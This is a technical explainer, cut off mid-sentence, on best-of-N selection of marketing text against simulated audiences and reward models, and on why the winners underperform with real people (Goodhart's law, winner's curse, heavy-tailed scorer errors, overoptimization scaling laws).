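# Best-of-N selection against simulated audiences and how its winners fare with real people

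## How a simulated audience picks a winner

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from a generative model without retraining it. The model writes N candidates, a scorer gives each one a number, and the user keeps the candidate with the highest number. When the text is meant to influence people (to get an email opened, a headline clicked, an opinion changed), its success depends on how they react. Collecting real reactions takes time and money, so companies and researchers have turned to simulated audiences. A simulated audience is a model, or a group of prompted models, whose answers stand in for the reactions of real people.

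Suppose a shop emails its customers every week and wants the subject line that gets the most opens. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes 1,000 subject lines, the candidates.
2. The simulated audience scores every line. This number is the proxy score, since it stands in for the opens the shop cares about.
3. The shop keeps the line with the highest proxy score and throws away the other 999.
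4. The email goes out under that line, and some customers open it. Their behaviour is the human response.

Customers see only the winning line, at the last step. The shop has already dropped the other 999, so nobody will find out whether one of them was better.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version of this, which Meta runs on promotional emails and push notifications. A language model writes five alternatives to a human copywriter's text, and a scoring model ranks them. The language model is then given the ranking, identifies what the better versions have in common and writes five more, and the scoring model ranks all ten. Meta does many such runs in parallel, and human reviewers look at the top text from each. The shop in the example sends its single winner to everybody, whereas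 Meta first tests a slate, or short list, of candidates on real recipients.

### Three kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a prompted judge, a general language model that predicts or role-plays a reaction, with no training on records of real reactions. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tried several such judges on news headlines. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten pairs of headlines per request and had it predict which headline in each pair would get more clicks. A judge can also be prompted to rate each line, which is more convenient when there are 1,000 to sort.

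In a persona panel, the user prompts many judges, each with a description of a different person, and averages their answers. The idea comes from silicon sampling, which replaces human survey respondents with language models conditioned on personal profiles. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) at Amazon built panels of 935 personas from anonymized shopping records. Each persona looks at the competing designs, writes out some reasoning and rates every design from 1 to 10. The panel's prediction is the difference between two designs' average ratings, with a margin of error based on the spread across personas. The ratings rank the designs against each other but don't forecast how many people will click.

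The way personas see the designs greatly affects their accuracy. When each persona rated one design at a time, Benomar and colleagues got the direction right in 8 of 20 tests on clicks and 9 of 20 on subscriptions, which is about chance. When the same panel saw the designs side by side, it was right in 15 tests on clicks and 16 on subscriptions. Comparing every pair is hard in a large search, because 1,000 subject lines make 499,500 pairs, and 935 personas would have to judge each one. Showing each line next to the same reference line, such as last week's, takes far fewer comparisons.

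A reward model, finally, is a model trained on human choices or behaviour to give each candidate a score. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on past experiments at Meta, using only the order in which texts finished within the same experiment, since a text from a December campaign and one from a July campaign faced different audiences. The model learns a score s such that

P(text A beats text B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)),

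where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores mean anything: a lead of 0.3 corresponds to winning about 57% of the time. Jung and An fitted click counts directly. Their model reads a headline and compares the probability of "click" as the next word with that of "skip", and training adjusts it until those odds reproduce how often readers clicked. A separate term soaks up the appeal of the article itself, so that a dull headline on a great story earns nothing from the story.

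### What people say and what they do

Studies measure "human response" in different ways. In a trial at the Japanese marketplace Mercari, *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) recorded opens, clicks on the items in the email, purchases and unsubscriptions for the same model-written titles. A subject line can easily get many opens and also many unsubscriptions. Other studies record ratings or changes of opinion, which are self-reports rather than actions.

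What people say they want, which economists call their stated preference, can conflict with what they choose, their revealed preference. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from the timelines of 806 Twitter users and asked them, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Twitter's ranking picked tweets by predicted engagement, and earlier experiments at the company had found that it kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed. Yet the users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

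This distinction determines what a simulated audience's score is a proxy for. A prompted judge or persona panel answers a question, so its answers may resemble what people would say in a survey. A reward model learns from whatever its training data records, such as clicks or ratings. The two approaches can pick different winners, as they did for a pair of headlines from Jung and An. "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew clicks from 0.27% of readers. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", on the same article, drew clicks from 1.20%. Both models that were only prompted chose the Batman headline, and the model trained on clicks chose the other. Jung and An selected this pair to illustrate this kind of error, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

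### Why not ask the customers

The shop could skip the simulation and measure opens directly with an A/B test. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the standard design, in which software randomly splits users between the existing version and a new one, logs what they do, and compares the averages. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. A test with more than two versions is called an A/B/n test.

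The news site Upworthy tested nearly everything it published on its own visitors. For each article, editors created several packages, each with a headline and an image. The site showed visitors one at random, and a dashboard counted clicks until the editors felt they had seen enough. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reports 32,487 experiments between January 2013 and April 2015, which assigned visitors to packages 538 million times. Even with that much traffic, an experiment compared only about five packages on average.

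The reason is statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give the usual rule of thumb for the number of users each version needs:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the response and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance threshold. Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the required audience. In the worked example, 7.19% of users respond to the existing version. Detecting a relative improvement of 10% then takes over 20,000 users per version, detecting 5% takes over 80,000, and detecting 2% takes 516,325.

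Testing 1,000 subject lines would thus take more than 20 million recipients to detect a 10% improvement. Detecting a 2% improvement would take 516 million, nearly as many as all the visitor assignments in Upworthy's archive. Even these figures are too low, because the rule is for comparing only two versions. If the shop compared its usual line with 999 equally effective ones at the 5% threshold, about 25 would look significantly better by luck.

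Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of experiments at large companies, report that improvements are typically below 1% and rarely exceed 2 or 3%. Many of those experiments tested buttons, colours and layouts, and wording can have a larger effect, as the fourfold gap between the two superhero headlines suggests. But Upworthy's average package reached only about 3,600 visitors, of whom 1.5% clicked. By the rule above, that is only enough to detect improvements of roughly 50% or more.

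Something has to cut 1,000 lines down to a handful before any customer sees them. Traditionally, an editor chose by taste, which has a poor record. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, and they quote a practitioner at Quicken Loans who, after five years of running tests, guessed the outcome right about 33% of the time. A simulated audience does not have to be very accurate to compete with that, and it uses no traffic. Lee and colleagues argue that now that advertising candidates are easy to generate, the bottleneck has moved from writing them to evaluating them. A simulator is the obvious way to evaluate more of them.

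### Goodhart's law and the cost of searching harder

Picking a winner by its simulated score is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to human responses as well as simulated ones. Kohavi and Longbotham warn against using query share as a short-term goal for a search engine, because a worse engine forces people to search again, which raises the number of queries. With a simulated audience, the measure is the proxy score. Among ordinary subject lines, a high score may be a decent sign that customers will open the email. Choosing the highest score out of 1,000 makes the score a target, and a line can reach the top because it appeals to customers or because of an error in the simulator.

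The pressure that selection puts on the score depends on N, but N is an awkward unit for measuring it. Researchers mostly use the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far selection has moved the output from what the generator would normally write. If π(y) is the probability that the generator writes line y, and π_N(y) is the probability that y is the winner of N, then the KL divergence is the average of log(π_N(y)/π(y)) over winners, with natural logarithms.

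For best-of-N there is a short way to the answer, because only the ranking matters. Give every line the generator could write its percentile u under the proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary line is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of N lines falls below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so winners have density N·u^(N−1) at u. Averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives

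KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Candidates searched (N) | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats |

The last row is the largest search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 takes 990 more lines and adds 4.5 nats, while going on to 60,000 takes another 59,000 lines and adds only 4.1. Search effort is measured on a logarithmic scale because the winner of N comes, roughly, from the top 1/N of what the generator can write. Each doubling of N halves that slice, whether from 10 to 20 or from 30,000 to 60,000.

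For years papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, for which the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of generators. The formula is nearly exact when the generator hardly ever repeats itself, meaning that N² times the probability of its most likely output is far below 1. For 1,000 subject lines, every line's probability would have to be far below one in a million. Subject lines are short, and a model given the same prompt 1,000 times may well repeat some of them, in which case the shop has searched less widely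 than 5.9 nats suggests.

### Less than predicted, flat, or falling

On the proxy score, the winner looks good whatever happens. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of N beats a fresh draw from the generator with probability at most N/(N + 1), which for 1,000 lines is 99.9%, and it comes very close to that when repeats are rare. The result follows from ranking alone and would hold just as well for a scorer that handed out numbers at random. Only the human response can show whether the search was worth anything, and as N grows it can do three different things. The open rates below are invented, for a shop whose average generated line gets 20%:

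| Open rate of the winner | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's prediction | 23% | 26% | 28% |
| Real rate, gain smaller than predicted | 21.5% | 23% | 24% |
| Real rate, gain stops growing | 21.5% | 23% | 23% |
| Real rate, gain falls | 21.5% | 23% | 22% |

A gain that is smaller than predicted is disappointing, but a larger search still improves the result. Once the gain stops growing, further search only wastes computing power. If the gain falls, the shop would have done better to search less. Only this last case is overoptimization, the stage at which further search raises the proxy score while the true response falls. Gao and colleagues define the word in much the same way, but they also measure it by the gap between the proxy and true scores, and by that looser standard all three rows would qualify. Even after the gain falls, the winner can be better than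 a line chosen without selection. In the bottom row, the winner of 60,000 still beats an average line by two points.

The three real rows are identical up to N = 1,000. If a shop tested its winner from 1,000 lines against an ordinary line, it would find a gain of three points where the simulator had predicted six, and it could not tell from that result which row applied to it. To find out, it would have to test winners from searches of several sizes on real customers.

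## Why picking the top score also picks the simulator's mistakes

The simulator's errors, especially about the lines it ranks highest, determine whether the real gain keeps growing, levels off or falls as N increases. In the simplest model, scores and real responses together follow a normal distribution. The real gain is then smaller than predicted at every N but keeps growing.

### Normal errors

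Let S be a subject line's proxy score and T its human response, each counted in standard deviations above the average generated line. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 for a simulator that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. If S and T are jointly normal, then

T = r·S + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that is independent of S. Z holds everything about a line's appeal that the simulator misses. Best-of-N selection looks only at S, so winners are no better on Z than other lines, and their average Z is zero. That leaves

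expected true gain = r · m_N,

where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The winner's score also averages m_N, so a shop that takes the score at face value expects a gain of m_N and gets (1 − r)·m_N less. The table gives the true gain in standard deviations, with the shortfall in brackets.

| N | Predicted gain | True gain, r = 0.3 | True gain, r = 0.5 | True gain, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
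| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 (1.08) | 0.77 (0.77) | 1.23 (0.31) |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 (1.76) | 1.25 (1.25) | 2.01 (0.50) |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 (2.27) | 1.62 (1.62) | 2.59 (0.65) |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 (2.70) | 1.93 (1.93) | 3.08 (0.77) |

The true gain cannot fall in this model, because m_N rises with every extra draw and r stays the same. It grows more slowly as N increases, since m_N grows roughly like √(2 log N). At r = 0.5, going from 10 lines to 100 adds 0.48 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.31. A better simulator helps far more than a bigger search. Picking from ten lines with a correlation of 0.8 gives a larger true gain than picking from 10,000 with a correlation of 0.3. The row of invented open rates above where the gain is merely smaller than predicted follows this model, with r = 0.5 and a standard deviation of just under two percentage points.

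In some real searches, the gain grows at about this rate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model judged answers to open-ended questions and a larger model graded its picks. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2, compared with the 2.1 predicted by the normal model.

The r in the formula is the correlation among candidates competing for the same slot, which can be much lower than the correlation a validation study reports. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated 0.47 with reference scores, but much of that came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Similarly,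 a simulator may correctly predict that Black Friday emails get more opens than February ones, but that doesn't help choose February's subject line.

In the normal model, the winner captures a share r of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve, whatever N is. GPT-5's picks captured 21%, somewhat below the 27% this implies. One likely reason is that the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs of answers Landesberg compared were tied. Ties also limit the gain from larger searches. If a judge gives its top score to one line in 100, a search of 10,000 lines leaves about 100 tied for first, and the shop has to pick among them at random. With an underlying correlation of 0.5, the true gain then stops at about 1.3 standard deviations, however many more lines the shop generates.

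### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

This shortfall is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to each of them. Each makes its own estimate, the company with the highest estimate wins, and it usually pays too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that among ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate wins only if all nine rivals guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Best-of-N selection differs in that a single judge scores many items and the items vary in quality, so the winner scores highest partly because it is better.

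Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied this second situation and showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be 0.85 worse off than predicted. This shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. It is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures are from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a simulation error had made most of the original ones too small. Subject lines that one model writes from one prompt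 tend to resemble each other, so the shop should expect a shortfall nearer the high end of this range.

Suppose the simulator forecasts an open rate for each line, and each forecast is the true rate plus an independent error. If the errors have three times the variance of the true rates, the forecasts correlate with the true rates at 0.5, and on average only a quarter of a line's predicted lead over the average is real. The forecasts also have twice the standard deviation of the true rates. The winner of 1,000 lines then has a predicted lead of 6.5 standard deviations of the true rates and a real lead of 1.6. The table above shows a smaller gap between predicted and real leads because it first rescales the scores to vary as much as the responses.

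*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) expresses the same result with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. If a farmer breeds only from the tallest plants, the offspring are taller than average but shorter than their parents, because only a share h² of the variation in height is heritable. For the shop, h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real appeal, which is one quarter here.

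Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and in the normal case it amounts to shrinking every estimate towards the mean:

corrected forecast = average + h² × (forecast − average).

If the average line gets 20% and the simulator forecasts 32% for the winner, the corrected forecast is 23%. With the right h², the expected disappointment is zero. The shop can learn h² only from past lines that have both simulator scores and real open rates. Asking the simulator the same question several times measures only how much its answers vary, so it won't reveal a mistake the simulator makes every time.

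Shrinking every line's forecast by the same factor corrects the shop's expectations but doesn't change which line wins. The winner can change when some estimates are noisier than others, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Suppose a handful of personas rated line A, giving a forecast of 26% with h² = 0.25, and the full panel rated line B, giving 24% with h² = 0.75. Shrinking lowers A's forecast to 21.5% and B's to 23%, so B should win.

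A shop can run into the same problem with only one candidate if it switches to a new line only when the simulator predicts an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change whose true effect is -1, estimated with an error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In the cases where the estimate is positive and the change goes ahead, the error averages about 1.5.

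### One bad line in a thousand

None of this makes the real gain fall. It falls only if the simulator's ranking is wrong at the top in a way that the overall correlation does not show.

Here is an invented example. The simulator has a correlation of 0.5 with real responses, as before, except that one generated line in 1,000 triggers an error. Perhaps it contains some phrase that the simulator wildly overrates. Such a line always beats every normal line, and its true value is −1, one standard deviation below average. The chance that N lines include no faulty one is 0.999^N, so the expected true gain is

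0.999^N × 0.5·m_N − (1 − 0.999^N).

| N | Chance that a faulty line wins | Gain without the fault | Gain with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.62 | −0.04 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.93 | −1.00 |

The gain peaks at around 80 lines. At 1,000 lines the shop would do slightly better by sending a line at random, and at 10,000 it almost certainly sends a bad one. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of lines grows. The fault would be hard to detect in an ordinary validation study. If faulty lines score five standard deviations above average, they lower the overall correlation only from 0.50 to 0.49, and a sample of 100 lines has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

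Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general rule behind this. Let Q(u) be the average human response to lines at percentile u of the proxy score. The winner's expected response is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. The weight N·u^(N−1) is the density of winners that also gave the KL formula. At N = 1,000, half of all winners come from the top 0.07% of lines. Gui and colleagues prove that the gain can fall only if Q turns down somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then drops, so does the gain, and once an extra line stops helping, no larger search will do better. In the invented example, Q rises steadily up to the 99.9th percentile and then drops to −1.

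If two simulators rank lines equally well except within the top share δ, the expected responses to their winners differ by at most a fraction 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of possible responses. For δ = 0.001, that is 1% of the range at N = 10 and 63% at N = 1,000. A fault in the top δ therefore stays practically invisible until N is around 1/δ, so a steady rise in gains up to N = 100 is weak evidence of what happens at N = 10,000.

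### Light and heavy tails

The one-in-1,000 fault is a simplified example of an error with an unusual tail. A distribution's tail describes how quickly large values become rare. Normally distributed errors have a light tail, so with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 6 is about 250 times rarer than an error of 5. Power-law errors have a heavy tail. If their probability density falls with the fourth power of size, an error of 6 is about half as common as an error of 5, and an error of 100 is only 4% rarer than an error of 99.

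A very high score can come from a very good line or from a very large error by the simulator. If the errors are normally distributed, a very large error is much less likely than one a unit smaller, so the highest scores still tend to come from good lines. If the errors have a heavy tail, the two error sizes are almost equally likely. An extreme score then indicates only that the simulator made an extreme error, and the line itself is average.

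Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into theorems. They write the proxy score as the true response plus an error and ask what happens to the average true response of texts that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. Their result for heavy tails has these assumptions:

- The error is independent of the true response.
- The true response has a finite average.
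- The error is subexponential, roughly meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it alone.
- The tail of the true response is thinner than the error's tail by more than a factor proportional to the threshold.

The average true response then returns to that of an unselected text. The result for light tails also assumes independence, but it requires the error's tail to shrink faster than any exponential and the true response to have no upper limit. Under those conditions, the true response grows without limit.

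In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) look instead at the correlation between score and true response within the top-scoring few per cent. They call Goodhart's law weak when that correlation goes to zero, so that selecting more strictly is useless, and strong when it turns negative, so that selecting more strictly does harm. With normal errors, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. If the true response has an upper limit, the correlation reaches zero at a certain threshold and stays there with exponential errors, and turns negative with power-law errors.

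When the simulator's errors follow a power law, a rough rule is that keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if simulated and true responses have an overall correlation of 0.99. That threshold corresponds to picking the best of about seven lines. The rule assumes that the true response has an upper limit. If the true response instead has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation at the top goes to 1 and searching harder works well. Open rates cannot exceed 100%, so this exception doesn't apply to them. It might apply to numbers of shares, if a few posts go viral and the simulator's errors are less extreme than those successes.

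Gui and colleagues obtain the same pattern for best-of-N itself, assuming true responses have upper and lower limits. The first three rows also require the errors to be independent of the true response.

| Simulator's error | True gain as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| Exponential tails on both sides (Laplace) | Levels off |
| Power law | Returns to zero, after any early rise |
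| Normal, but largest for the worst lines | Can end below zero |

Heavy tails do not always reduce the gain within a realistic number of candidates. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues saw the gain fall clearly with the heavier tails they tried. With a tail only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls.

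The word "catastrophic" in Kwa and colleagues' title refers mainly to a worse problem, which arises when a developer trains a model to maximize a proxy score with a penalty on KL divergence. If the score has a heavy tail, the trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score by producing a vastly overrated text on very rare occasions. Its KL divergence stays close to zero, so the penalty does not prevent this.

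Best-of-N cannot go wrong in quite this way, because the winner must be one of the N texts the generator wrote. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed how this limits the winner's score. They assumed that the probability of a score exceeding t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. Normal tails have θ = 2, exponential tails have θ = 1, and heavy tails have θ below 1. Under this assumption and a technical condition linking scores to texts, the winner's average score exceeds the generator's by at most an amount of order (log N)^(1/θ). Going from 10 texts to 1,000 triples log N, which multiplies the leading term of the bound by 1.7 for normal tails and by 9 for θ = ½.

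The bound keeps the score from exploding, but it applies only to the score. Tails with θ below 1 are also subexponential, so Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies to them too, and the true gain can still shrink back to zero as the search grows. Power-law tails are too heavy for the bound to apply.

### When bad lines have the largest errors

The reassuring results for normal errors all assume that the size of the error has nothing to do with how good the line is. Without that assumption, normal errors can cause a fall too. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems with right and wrong answers. They suppose that a scorer gives right answers a higher score on average, with normal scores in both groups, but that the scores of wrong answers vary more. Small searches then favour right answers, and large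 ones favour wrong answers. The best wrong answer's score catches up with the best right answer's at roughly

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. The crossover is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose good subject lines average one point more than bad ones and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the bad lines' standard deviation is 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000 lines. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.5 at about 7. It is easy to imagine a simulator like that, one that scores plain, competent lines consistently and is erratic about gimmicks.

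A scorer can rank most pairs correctly and still give smaller gains as N grows. This happened in one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where errors were largest for bad candidates and the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct the extreme case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance for good and bad options, but the tail gets heavier as the options get worse. The true value of the selected options then falls without limit.

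Evidence is mixed about which case real scorers fall into. Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores that one reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the distribution was close to normal. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, however, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among answers to school maths problems and found that accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

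Kwa and colleagues think such falls, including those Gao and colleagues measured, happen because errors depend on quality. They allow that Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the public ones, but dependence on quality looks more likely because it doesn't require the scores to be unusual. It would also mean that plotting the scores is a poor safety check. Gui and colleagues did worse than chance when they used only the spread of the top scores to predict where a smaller search would do better. The true quality of the top-ranked answers predicted this almost perfectly.

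### What a heavy tail would mean for the shop

A persona that rates lines from 1 to 10 cannot make errors with a heavy tail in the mathematical sense, because its scores are bounded. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded scores as a way to prevent the catastrophic case in training. They offer little protection in best-of-N, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. Compressing the scores into a range from 1 to 10 leaves the same line on top unless it creates ties. For the shop, the practical equivalent of a heavy tail is a ranking in which error contributes more to a line's position the higher the line ranks.

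How this could happen depends on the scorer. A reward model's score has no upper limit. If a certain word appeared in a few very successful headlines in its training data, the model might raise a line's score each time the line repeats that word, far beyond anything it saw in training. A prompted judge might give full marks to any line that resembles an example of excellent copy. In a panel of 935 personas, one persona's absurd 10 moves the average by at most 0.01, so the average can be extremely wrong only if most of the personas make the same error.

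Showing customers a random sample of lines would almost never reveal such a fault, because the sample would contain so few top-scoring lines. In the invented example, there is a 98% chance that none of 20 random lines is faulty. If the shop instead ran 20 separate searches of 1,000 lines each and tested the 20 winners, about 13 would be faulty.

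## How fast the gains fade in laboratory measurements

Measuring how the real gain changes with N would take an enormous number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for the true human response. This let them plot whole curves of gain against N, and later studies have copied the design.

### A large model in place of the audience

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human judgments of answers to written instructions. Gao and colleagues generated answers with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, scored pairs of them with the gold model and recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy picked the answer it rated highest out of N, and the gold model scored that answer. Like the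 true gains in the normal model, gold scores are in standard deviations, with the average unselected answer at zero.

A separate search for every N would waste most of the answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a short explainer, describes a more economical method. It takes one pool of S answers, ranks them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to S, and considers every possible subset of N answers at once. The answer at rank j wins a random subset with probability

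C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging the true scores with these weights gives the winner's expected true score for every N up to S. A shop that had real open rates for a pool of lines could draw its own curve this way. As N approaches S, the estimate depends on fewer and fewer top-ranked answers, so it takes many prompts to average out the luck.

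On a single prompt, the gold score changes erratically as N grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy model with 12 million parameters selected the winning answers. At N = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000 it was an answer about a tornado, at −0.34, and at N = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, at 0.55. The winner's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95 without ever falling. The gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", though few people would.

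### The curve and its peak

Averaged over many instructions, the gold score of the winner followed a simple formula. With d for the square root of the KL divergence,

R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where R is the gain over an unselected answer, and a and b are constants that depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying several on data up to N = 1,000. Only then did they run the search up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well.

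The constant a describes how fast the gain grows at first. In the normal model, the gain is r·m_N, and m_N is within about 10% of √2·d, so the gain is roughly a straight line with a = √2·r and b = 0. The constant b describes how strongly the curve bends away from that line. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may still give higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

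The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which reaches zero at

d = a/2b.

There the gain is a²/4b. To turn the position of the peak into a number of candidates, square d to get the KL divergence and use the formula KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. For all but the smallest searches the last term is close to 1, so

N ≈ exp(d² + 1).

The table applies this to invented scorers that all have a = 1. The last column gives the N at which the gain first reaches three quarters of its maximum. This happens at half the peak's d, or equivalently a quarter of its KL divergence.

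| b | d at the peak | N at the peak | Gain at the peak | N for three quarters of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.5 | 25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 150 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 12 |
| 0.17 | 3.0 | 22,000 | 1.50 | 25 |

Because N depends exponentially on the square of d, a small change in the scorer can greatly change the best N. Reducing b from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the best N almost tenfold but increases the gain at the peak by only a quarter. The best N is therefore unlikely to be predictable to better than an order of magnitude. But the curve is flat near the peak, so stopping far too early still yields most of the gain.

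The fall is also gentler than in the invented example of the one-in-1,000 fault, where the gain peaked at around 80 lines and was gone by 1,000. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain returns to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence, so a gain that peaked at 80 lines would disappear only at about two million. Their proxies apparently got worse gradually, without a single fault taking over, though a different scorer could still have such a fault.

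The formula covers only the gold score. Gao and colleagues found no good fit for the proxy score, which kept rising, so forecasts of the gap between the two scores are less reliable than forecasts of the gold score's gain.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them, so best-of-N reaches its peak at a smaller divergence. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, models trained by reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true response began to fall, and that best-of-N needs about 60,000 samples to move that far. Because best-of-N peaks at a smaller divergence, 60,000 is not a safe N.

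Other scorers may not produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, describes theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true response can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. An imperfect scorer can even be harmless, since one that overrates every line by the same amount picks the same winners as a perfect scorer.

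### Bigger scorers, more data and better writers

As proxies grew larger, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the best achievable gold score rose. The trend was regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak score for a given size. Their two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters hardly beat guessing.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and larger proxies needed almost as many to improve. Repeating the same comparisons was no substitute for adding new ones. A proxy that guesses has a validation loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. The extra passes did not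 change the gold score.

A shop that tests two subject lines every week collects 52 comparisons a year and would need about 38 years to reach 2,000. That threshold applies to GPT-3-era models and a broad range of instructions, so a newer model that judges only subject lines may need fewer. Even so, a small sender is unlikely to have enough data of its own to train a reward model from scratch.

Gao and colleagues compared only two generator sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger generator wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If this carries over to subject lines, a shop that switches to a better writing model gets better lines, but it can't usefully search through more candidates than before with the same scorer.

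### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the scorer and K is the KL divergence that selection is allowed to use, the achievable gain grows like

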